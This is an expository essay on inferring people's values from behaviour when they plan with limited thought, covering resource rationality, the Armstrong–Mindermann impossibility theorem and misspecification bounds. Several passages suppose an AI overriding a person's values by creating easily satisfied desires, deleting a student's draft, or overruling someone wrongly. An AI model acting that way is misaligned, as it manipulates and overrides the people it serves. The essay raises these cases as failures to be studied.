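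The softmax model did slightly better than the full model on maze animations where the agent took only a few stray steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling game, probably because the agent undid them within a move or two, which looks much like noise. The comparison somewhat favoured the full model, because Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations to contain the mistakes it describes. They also fitted every model to the same judgements they used to compare the models, although the full model kept most of its lead under other settings. The experiments are good evidence that people allow for these mistakes when they interpret others, but not of how often people make them.

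Viewers could infer a person's goal despite a mistake, even without understanding the mistake. When asked afterwards about the spelling game, 70% noticed that something had gone wrong, but only 20% correctly identified mistakes in carrying out a plan.

The line for mistaken goals makes the strong assumption that the agent really wants g₀ throughout, so any departure from it is a temporary confusion. This is reasonable for spelling. But if a smoker resolves in January to quit and drops the idea in March, the model would treat the January goal as her real one, whether she lost sight of it or changed her mind after thinking again.

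### Inferring how much someone thinks

People differ in how far ahead they plan, and the same person plans further on some occasions than on others. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much an agent plans along with its goal. They point out that in a softmax model, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but chooses the blue one when the orange star takes a harder search, even though the best route isn't any longer. The natural conclusion is that the agent prefers orange but can't search very far. An assistant who knew this could help by giving a hint about the first turn.

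If β is the number of steps a person can search, R is their reward function and i labels the person, then

π(a | s) = Σ P(β | i) · π(a | s; R, β),

where the sum runs over possible budgets. The calculation is cheap for any search that improves step by step, because one long search also shows what the person would have chosen with each smaller budget.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in a maze, with budgets from 1 to 20 steps. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. They attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards. So even when the agents searched exactly as the model assumed, their values were harder to recover than their limits.

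Jacob and colleagues then fitted the model to people playing chess. A neural network trained on about six million moves from human games supplied the moves a person would typically consider and an evaluation of each position. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, which suggests that they measure something real. But they improved prediction only a little. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for the network alone and 43.8% for a rival method that varied how much players relied on search. The researchers could also assume that everyone wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that a budget and an unknown set of values can be inferred together from what people do.

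Limits on thinking also affect how people respond to suggestions. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an AI assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program, and a user who may reject a good change because it would take too long to check. The user accepts with probability

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, ΔV is how much the change is worth to the user, d is its size, ρ·g(d) is the burden of checking it, and κ is how decisively the user responds. Take κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d². A change of size 3 that is worth 3 to the user carries a burden of 4.5, so the user accepts it only 18% of the time. An assistant that ignored the burden would take the likely rejection as a sign that the user disliked the change.

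Zhu and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that an assistant learns most about this burden from suggestions that the user will probably reject. An assistant that tries only to get its suggestions accepted therefore misses useful evidence. They tested their method only on simulated users.

### Biases as economical thinking

A budget model describes how much people think. *Resource rationality* adds an explanation of why they think that much and in that way. According to Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, many biases are what we should expect from a mind that makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Of all the strategies h that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one maximises

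E[u(result)] − E[cost of thinking].

The penalty for planning includes the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses a simpler penalty, λN, where N is the number of planning operations and λ is a fixed amount for each one.

Suppose a woman must choose one of 20 pension funds. Each is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and checking a fund lowers her payoff by 4.

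| Strategy | Average value of the fund | Average cost of checking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one without checking | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Check four and take the best | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Take the first one worth at least 72 | 86 | 14 | 72 |
| Check all 20 and take the best | 95 | 80 | 15 |

The third strategy, Simon's satisficing, does best. She usually ends up with a fund near the top of the list, though about four times in five there is a better one further down. An observer who assumed that she had compared all 20 would infer a preference for whatever funds near the top of the list have in common. A resource-rational model explains the same choice by the effort of checking more funds.

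Lieder and Griffiths give similar explanations for other biases. People who can consider only a few possible outcomes do well to focus on the most important ones, which are often the best and the worst. This may be why some people fear flying and others play the lottery. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work that explains habits as a way to avoid costly planning when time is short.

The best recent evidence that people think longer when thinking helps more comes from chess. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search, and measured how much the deep-search move improved the player's chance of winning. Players thought for longer when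 the improvement was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search improved the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. Stronger players adjusted their time more, though the difference was modest.

*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the everyday skill of reading. Some evidence, however, suggests that people think inefficiently. Lieder and Griffiths report a finding that people gather more information than they should before making simple visual judgements.

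Models learned from large collections of human choices, such as Centaur, can predict behaviour without any such theory. But resource rationality has the advantage of extending to new situations, according to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), because researchers can work out the best strategy for a situation that nobody has studied. It also keeps a person's utilities separate from the cognitive limits that stop them from getting what they want, which helps in inferring their values.

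Resource-rational analysis also leaves the researcher a lot of freedom. When a model makes a wrong prediction, Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising and retesting its assumptions about the task, or about which mental operations people have and how much time and effort those take. This is a sensible way to study the mind when the researcher knows people's goals. If the goals are unknown, a researcher who can freely adjust the assumed time and effort could make almost any choice look like an efficient way to pursue almost any goal. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people's decisions.

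### Reflection as a larger budget

If a model separates a person's values from the limits on their thinking, we can simulate a first version of reflection by holding the values fixed, allowing more computation, and seeing what the model chooses. Russek and colleagues' chess program does this when it searches more deeply. In one position, a shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen. A deeper search shows that this would let the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so it recommends offering to exchange queens instead. The goal is to win in both cases, and a player who had made the first move would readily agree that the second was better.

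The formula behind Zhu and colleagues' model allows the same step for other choices. A person takes action a with probability

p(a) ∝ q(a) · exp(κU(a)),

where q(a) is how often they would take it by default, without thinking, and κ is how much effort they put into doing better. At κ = 0 they simply follow the default. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) shows that a bounded decision-maker of this kind turns into an ordinary maximiser of expected utility as the cost of thinking becomes negligible.

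Two hypothetical women each smoke on nine evenings out of ten. The first smokes purely from habit, with a default rate of 90%. She puts in no effort (κ = 0), although not smoking is worth 3 more to her than smoking. If we raise her κ to 2, she smokes on only 2% of evenings. The second has no habit either way (her default rate is 50%), but smoking is worth 2.2 more to her than not smoking, and her κ is 1. If we raise her κ to 2, she smokes on 99% of evenings. More effort moves the two women in opposite directions even though they behave identically now, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the model separates habit from preference.

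Raising the computation budget is attractive as an account of reflection because it relies on the person's own goals instead of someone else's idea of what is good for them. In cases like the chess position, it also produces reasons that the person can check. But more computation does not correct a false belief unless the person already has the evidence against it. It is also unclear which limits on time and effort we should remove. The woman with the pension funds may be glad that she didn't spend her afternoon comparing all 20, but a version of her who could compare them without using any time or effort would have no reason to value the time she saved.

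The largest omission is that thinking can change a person's values. A chess player who thinks for longer still wants to win, but a smoker who thinks for a month may find that she cares less about the calm that cigarettes bring, or less about living to ninety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, the smoker forms some of her preferences only by thinking, and no increase in κ will reveal them, because U is a fixed input to the calculation.

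Models of people who improve with experience have the same gap. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about the learner, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. But they assume that the learner pursues the same reward function throughout. If a smoker gradually gave up cigarettes, such a model would treat her as having learned to get what she had always wanted, even if what she wanted had changed.

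Another commenter under Christiano's post suggested giving real people more and more information and time to deliberate, and having the AI extrapolate to where they were heading. This would allow their values to change, but someone would still need a standard of reflection to choose what information they get and in what order.

### Resource rationality as a prior

Resource rationality could supply the prior that the π example left open. An observer would give most weight to planners that make good use of limited thought. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered this idea but doubted it. They expected it to be extremely difficult in practice, and they thought it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". The second objection is close to Christiano's worry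 about reproductive success.

Lieder and Griffiths's account contains a partial answer. Their formula uses the person's own utility function, and they credit learning as well as evolution with finding good strategies. Learning can adapt a strategy to goals that evolution never selected for, such as winning at online chess, where players divide their time sensibly. But chess players find out within the hour whether their thinking helped. A smoker may wait thirty years to learn the result of her decision, and she makes it only once, so we have less reason to expect experience to have taught her to think about it well.

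Evolution may not have found the best strategies either. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem this view requires evolution to solve is itself computationally intractable. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's strategies are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational and say it is too early to know how close they come.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply more directly to Armstrong and Mindermann. They suggest building limits on computation time and memory into the prior, which they say "may avoid" the problem that many different values fit the same behaviour. The prior would favour interpretations on which people are trying, within those limits, to get what they want. The paper does not prove that this would narrow the possibilities to one.

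## Why choices alone do not separate values from mistakes

Every method described so far assumes something about how people go wrong, for example that they discount the future, search only a few steps ahead, or have false beliefs about which shops are open. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without any such assumption, an observer can learn nothing about someone's values. In their proof, as in Christiano's version of the problem, the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her for longer would not help.

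### Any values fit any behaviour

In their setup, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

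The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with her loving cigarettes, hating them, or caring only about something unrelated to smoking. Her policy rules out planners that could never produce it, but every reward function remains possible.

Suppose she faces only two situations, an evening at home and a morning at work, and can smoke or refrain in each. She smokes at home and refrains at work. All five of these explanations fit:

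| Explanation | Planner | Reward at home (smoke, refrain) | Reward at work (smoke, refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Does what she actually does, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Addicted | Smokes at home whatever the rewards, takes the best action at work | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
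| Addicted, reversed | Smokes at home whatever the rewards, takes the worst action at work | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. All three exist for any policy π. The indifferent pair, written (p_π, 0), describes a woman who wants nothing and acts by reflex. The greedy pair is (p_g, R_π), where R_π(s, a) is 1 if π(s) = a and 0 otherwise. It describes someone who wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), describes someone who always does what she least wants.

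An AI that tried to help her would act differently depending on which pair it believed. Under the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. Under the greedy pair, it would light her evening cigarette, which is the mimicry that Christiano described. Under the anti-greedy pair, it would take the cigarette away at home and press one on her at work. Under the addicted pair, which is the one most people would find sensible, it would take the cigarette away at home and leave her alone at work.

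The last row of the table uses a general trick. Any planner p has a reversed planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so for every explanation of a person's choices, there is another that produces the same choices, in which she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

Two exactly opposite reward functions can both plausibly explain the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but her opponent has been betting as if he had that hand. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

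Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling all of a person's rewards does not change what she should do. The same behaviour may be optimal under two reward functions in one environment, but an observer who knows that she acts optimally can often tell them apart by watching her in others. Watching her in more environments does not help when her planner is unknown, because the policy already specifies what she would do in all of them.

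In terms of Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of the policy given the rewards,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. Without P(p), a prior over planners, this has no value. Evans and colleagues supplied one by restricting the planners they considered. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

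### What a wrong guess can cost

An AI that doesn't know what someone wants might still hope to act cautiously enough to avoid doing much harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how little caution can achieve. The *regret* of a policy is how much reward it loses compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here π is the AI's policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. For every π,

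max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R′),

where the maximum on the left is over reward functions R, and the one on the right is over both policies π′ and reward functions R′. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done, and the person's behaviour can't exclude that reward function.

The bound follows from pairing each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more, and we can choose R to make the gap as large as possible.

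Suppose an AI must either hand the smoker a cigarette or withhold it, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the AI always makes the same choice, its regret could be 2, the maximum, because it doesn't know which one she wants. The most cautious policy is to toss a coin, which has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whether or not she wants the cigarette.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to tell help from manipulation. A person's policy includes what she would do after seeing a manipulative advertisement. If she then buys the product, she may still be rational and now want it, or her values may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour has high regret under her reward function, so an observer has to know that function to recognise overriding. They add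 that an AI might override someone's values even if it thought the first explanation very unlikely, because creating a new desire could have the highest expected reward if the desire were easy enough to satisfy.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones, which look contrived but are very simple. Researchers usually rely on this preference to escape *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that a learner that assumes nothing about its problem can do no better than any other.

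They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A short extra instruction (run the planner on the reward function) turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each degenerate pair can be written as the policy plus a few short instructions. For the indifferent pair, these are to ignore the rewards and return π. For the greedy pair, they are to give a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, then pick the action with the largest reward. All the degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation.

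Suppose the smoker's policy takes a million bits to describe, the degenerate explanation adds 100 bits for the wrapper, and the sensible explanation adds 10,000 bits to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes the degenerate explanation 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Observing her for longer would not change this ratio, since both explanations predict everything she does.

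Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs. A difference of a few bits in length can still shift the probabilities somewhat, but the direction of the shift depends on trivial details unrelated to the smoker, such as whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum than for finding a minimum.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped that a prior accounting for computing time and memory might narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add running time to program length. The indifferent pair is as fast as the policy, because it runs the policy once. The greedy pair can avoid the slow step of evaluating every action if its planner recognises this kind of reward function, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also wanted the prior to favour people who are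 trying to get what they want. That counts against the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs but not the greedy pair, which describes a woman who gets exactly what she wants with no effort.

Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple does not help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. If we required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, someone could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

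### What the theorem leaves unproved

These proofs show that bad explanations are among the simplest. A preference for simplicity would lead us to choose them over the sensible explanation only if the sensible one were much more complex, as in the example with 10,000 extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and anyone who had that would probably have solved the original problem.

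Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible explanation of someone's choices needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes has to include the strength of each such effect, for each product and each person. Much of this detail might already be in the person's policy. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy isn't enough to determine which of a person's choices are mistakes, because people who know the same facts judge this differently. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to an Allais problem was rational. Their subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after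 hearing an argument for one side. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple rule, which they say is evidence but not proof.

The conjecture could be false. The smoker's policy includes everything she would say about her own mistakes, so a short rule such as "her values are what she says they are after a week's thought" might extract a sensible reward function without adding much complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, because her answers would depend on her history and on how the question was worded, and the rule would have to specify both. Even if the rule worked, the sensible explanation would only be about as simple as the degenerate ones and its own mirror image, so simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

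The proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the smoker is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which steps such as wrapping a policy or reversing a pair add at most c to the length of a program, for some c that seems small enough. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. This limits the theorem but doesn't offer a practical way around it, because someone designing the language with the symbol 0 would already need to know what the smoker values.

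People routinely judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises that they did not learn from observation, such as taking someone's regret as a sign that she made a mistake. They call these premises *normative assumptions*.

### Learning the mistakes from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues investigated how few assumptions might be enough to separate values from mistakes. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Random noise explains this badly, because it leaves an observer unable to tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong specific bias may be worse. An observer that assumes the student overvalues the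 present may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that deletes her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

To learn the planner from data instead, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, which excludes planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next. This is a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. It also isn't enough to separate values from mistakes, since a person who minimises −R in every task is just as consistent as one who maximises R.

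They tried two ways of excluding the mirror image. The first, described earlier, learned the planner from tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The second assumed that people are close to optimal, and learned the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour. The second coped better with a variety of simulated biases than a fixed assumption did, but in both methods the inaccuracy of the neural network outweighed the gain.

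That part of the result reflects the networks available at the time. The network was of a type introduced in 2016, and Shah and colleagues expected the approach to improve as such networks did. But a better network would still need the assumptions. For someone's deepest values, there may be no tasks with known rewards to learn from, and assuming that the smoker is close to optimal means assuming that she mostly wants to smoke.

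### A model that is nearly right

In practice, researchers choose a plausible planner and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The observer's model will therefore always be partly wrong, so the main concern is how much a small error can distort the inferred values.

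Steinhardt and Evans described in 2017 how such errors arise. An observer can check a model's predictions of what someone will do, but not its inferences about what she wants. If the model leaves out something that affects her behaviour, the observer will tend to mistake its effects for her values. For example, if a person keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, an observer whose model doesn't include forgetting may infer that resetting passwords is one of her goals. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

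Even deciding what counts as an action involves an assumption about values. In another of their examples, a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If software labels actions in video, recording this as a choice means assuming that reflexes express values, and nothing in the video can correct that assumption.

They also simulated a procrastinator, like the one who put off commenting on a friend's draft, and tracked how estimates of her preferences changed each day. She has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only for random noise gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, that probability returned almost to its starting value, because noise now accounted for her behaviour on all nine days. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave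 a high probability that she didn't care about the task.

Long-term plans are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal, but contains a small error about how the work leads to it, predicts only 98 days correctly. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore attribute the wrong values to her.

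The details of her work may not reveal its purpose or give the better model an advantage. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to expect that they would, but gave a counterexample from language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built around trees had predicted text less well than models that treated it as a chain of words. Centaur likewise predicts people's choices without any explicit account of what they value.

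The available records add to the problem. Companies hold many short snapshots of different people but few continuous records of one person's life, and those mostly cover online activity. They may show a student reading her course notes every evening without showing the exam she passed or the job she got. Shah, introducing the post on the Alignment Forum, noted that this worry would disappear if we had the person's entire policy. Even with the entire policy, the errors about forgetting and false belief would remain.

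### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about how far the inferred reward parameters θ̃ can be from the true ones, θ*, when the observer's model of a person is wrong. They measured the difference between the model and the person's real behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

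When choices are on a continuous scale, a model could describe a person almost perfectly and still get their values badly wrong. For any model, any set of observed actions, and any degree of accuracy short of perfection, there could be such a person, and the squared error in the parameters inferred for them would be more than half the largest possible.

Suppose people choose how much sugar to put in their coffee, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer sees someone choose exactly 1 and infers that they like sugar. But suppose that people who dislike sugar have a bias that strongly attracts them to 1 and amounts very close to it. If this range is narrow enough, they hardly ever choose an amount inside it, so the observer's model of them is almost perfectly accurate. But when one of them does choose such an amount, the observer's inference is completely wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such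 cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the choices the observer happens to see.

The encouraging result is a bound on the average error,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between model and person, given her true values and the situations she actually encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones. The reasoning is that an error of D in the model can make the true values fit the data only slightly worse than the inferred ones. If the fit worsens sharply with distance, the two can't be far apart.

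With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. With c = 0.01, the bound is 4, which is no help if the parameter lies between 0 and 1.

The bound holds only if behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple violation in a small grid, where going up is the best move when a parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

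They then measured the error under biases that were not designed to make it large. In grid worlds, simulated agents underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. Ten people provided data from Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every test, a more accurate model of the agent or player led to a smaller error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate report that *Human irrationality* found a similar pattern in 2021, when a wrong model produced large errors and improving the model reduced them.

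The Lunar Lander test was an easy case, though. The observer knew that everyone was trying to land on the pad, and the only unknown was its position, a single number. Hong and colleagues also made their model more accurate by mixing in increasing amounts of the players' actual behaviour. A researcher modelling the smoker has no similar way to ensure that each change makes the model more accurate.

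### When small errors grow

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. With a softmax model, the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly if the observer assumes the wrong amount of noise. They also identify the right actions whenever the person is more likely to take the best action in each situation than any other. That condition excludes systematic mistakes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the smoker if she usually has her evening cigarette but would be better off without it.

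No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors in these can make the results badly wrong, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

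For example, a woman can walk straight home or stop at a gym on the way. Going into the gym is worth −2 to her, getting home from the gym is worth 1, and walking straight home is worth 0. In a strange alternative, going into the gym is worth 898 and getting home from it is worth −999.

| Discount factor | Value of the gym route, true rewards | Value of the gym route, alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
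| 0.90 | −2 + 0.90 × 1 = −1.10 | 898 − 0.90 × 999 = −1.10 |
| 0.89 | −2 + 0.89 × 1 = −1.11 | 898 − 0.89 × 999 = 8.89 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart. With a factor of 0.89, the alternative rewards make going to the gym the better choice. An AI that inferred the alternative rewards using 0.90 and then planned for her using 0.89 would send her to the gym against her wishes. Published estimates of people's discount factors vary by far more than 0.01.

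A slightly wrong model of the world has a similar effect. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to take you straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A person who gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving along either diagonal gets 1 on average, so they would behave like someone who gets 1 for any move to the right. On a dry floor, where steps always go straight, the first person would avoid moving right, while the second would still seek it out.

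Small errors in observing the policy can matter just as much. A person who very slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one who very slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9%. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem also arises when reward functions must have a fixed overall size, so ruling out weak preferences like these is not enough.

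Hong and colleagues had reached a much more hopeful conclusion about discounting. They proved that the divergence between two agents grows at most in proportion to the difference in their discount factors, which under their assumptions limits the error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object to those assumptions. Hong and colleagues took for granted that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also measured error by the numerical distance between parameters, and two reward functions can be numerically very close but rank policies in opposite ways. (Their bound on the divergence is loose as well. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it comes to 20.)

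The two sets of results mostly concern different problems. Hong and colleagues' guarantee suits an observer who already knows which few quantities to estimate, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow the person to assign any value to almost any step, such as 898 to entering a gym, and they count a model as unsafe if it fails for a single pair of reward functions. They acknowledge that a smaller set of candidate reward functions could remove many of the failures. For example, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But for human values in general, nobody knows how to choose a set that is small enough to help and certain to include the person's real values.

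### Incomparable values that look like mistakes

All these results assume the person has a single reward function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who cannot rank some of her options because she values them in different ways. They prove that if she has to choose between such options, she will look boundedly rational to an AI that expects a complete ranking, even if she is fully rational. She may choose differently when she faces the same pair again, because neither option is better by her own standards.

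Suppose the smoker values both her health and her evenings with friends who smoke, but has no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Plan A is better for her health, and plan B gives her more time with her friends. When offered A or B, she picks each half the time. Plan A+ is like A but also saves her a little money. She always picks A+ over A, but still picks A+ over B only half the time.

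No softmax model can fit this. Under softmax, her even split between A and B implies that she values them equally, and her even split between A+ and B implies that she values those two equally as well. She should then value A and A+ equally and split evenly between them, but she never chooses A over A+. An observer using softmax choice would have to treat the discrepancy as noise, though she has made no mistake. The small improvement distinguishes her from someone who is merely indifferent between A and B, since an indifferent person would take A+ over B every time.

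The mistake affects how much an AI defers to her. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an AI assistant always has reason to leave decisions to a fully rational person, but it will leave them to a boundedly rational person only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what that person wants. An assistant that mistook her incomparable values for errors might therefore overrule her when she had made no error.

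Fine-tuning language models on human preferences can lead to this misreading, because annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI should not assume that people can rank everything. Repeating the question will not always expose the problem. If the smoker chose A the first time and kept choosing it out of habit, her choices would be consistent, and the observer would wrongly infer that she prefers health to friendship.

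## Assumptions that identify a person's present values

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish their values from their mistakes. Armstrong then tried to write down the premises people use when they judge each other's values. He defines a normative assumption as one that favours one pair of planner and reward function over another pair that produces exactly the same policy.

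Suppose an observer thinks the smoker is equally likely to want her evening cigarette or to smoke it by mistake, and both explanations fit everything she does and says. A normative assumption gives him a rule for changing the odds. The rule might double the odds of a mistake each time she says she wishes she hadn't smoked, so five such remarks would make a mistake 32 times as likely as the alternative. He could get the same result by adjusting his prior, though sometimes only one of the two calculations is practical. In *Normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong adds that such rules are part of the definition of a person's values, rather than a way of finding values that already existed, and that we can only ask whether the definition seems a good one to us.

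### Regret

Armstrong's first candidate assumption is that people reveal something true about what they value when they feel or express regret, in the everyday sense of wishing that things had gone differently. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say "I'm happy with my gift" if they get the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they get the phone.

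Their reward function has four weights. The first, α, is how much they prefer getting the sword to getting the phone. The second, β, is how much they like saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift. The last two, γ and δ, are how much that liking changes after the sword and after the phone. Armstrong considers only two planners, a fully rational one, p, and its reverse, −p, which always does what serves the person worst. The person's behaviour requires

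γ ≥ −β ≥ δ under p, or γ ≤ −β ≤ δ under −p.

Neither condition includes α, because the person did not choose the gift. If β is 0 and the other weights are 1 or −1, four explanations fit:

| Planner | α | γ, δ | What the person wants, and what happens | Fits the regret assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1, −1 | Wants the sword, wants to say so, succeeds | Yes |
| p | −1 | 1, −1 | Wants the phone, wants to hide it, succeeds | No |
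| −p | 1 | −1, 1 | Wants the sword, wants to hide it, fails | Yes |
| −p | −1 | −1, 1 | Wants the phone, wants to say so, fails | No |

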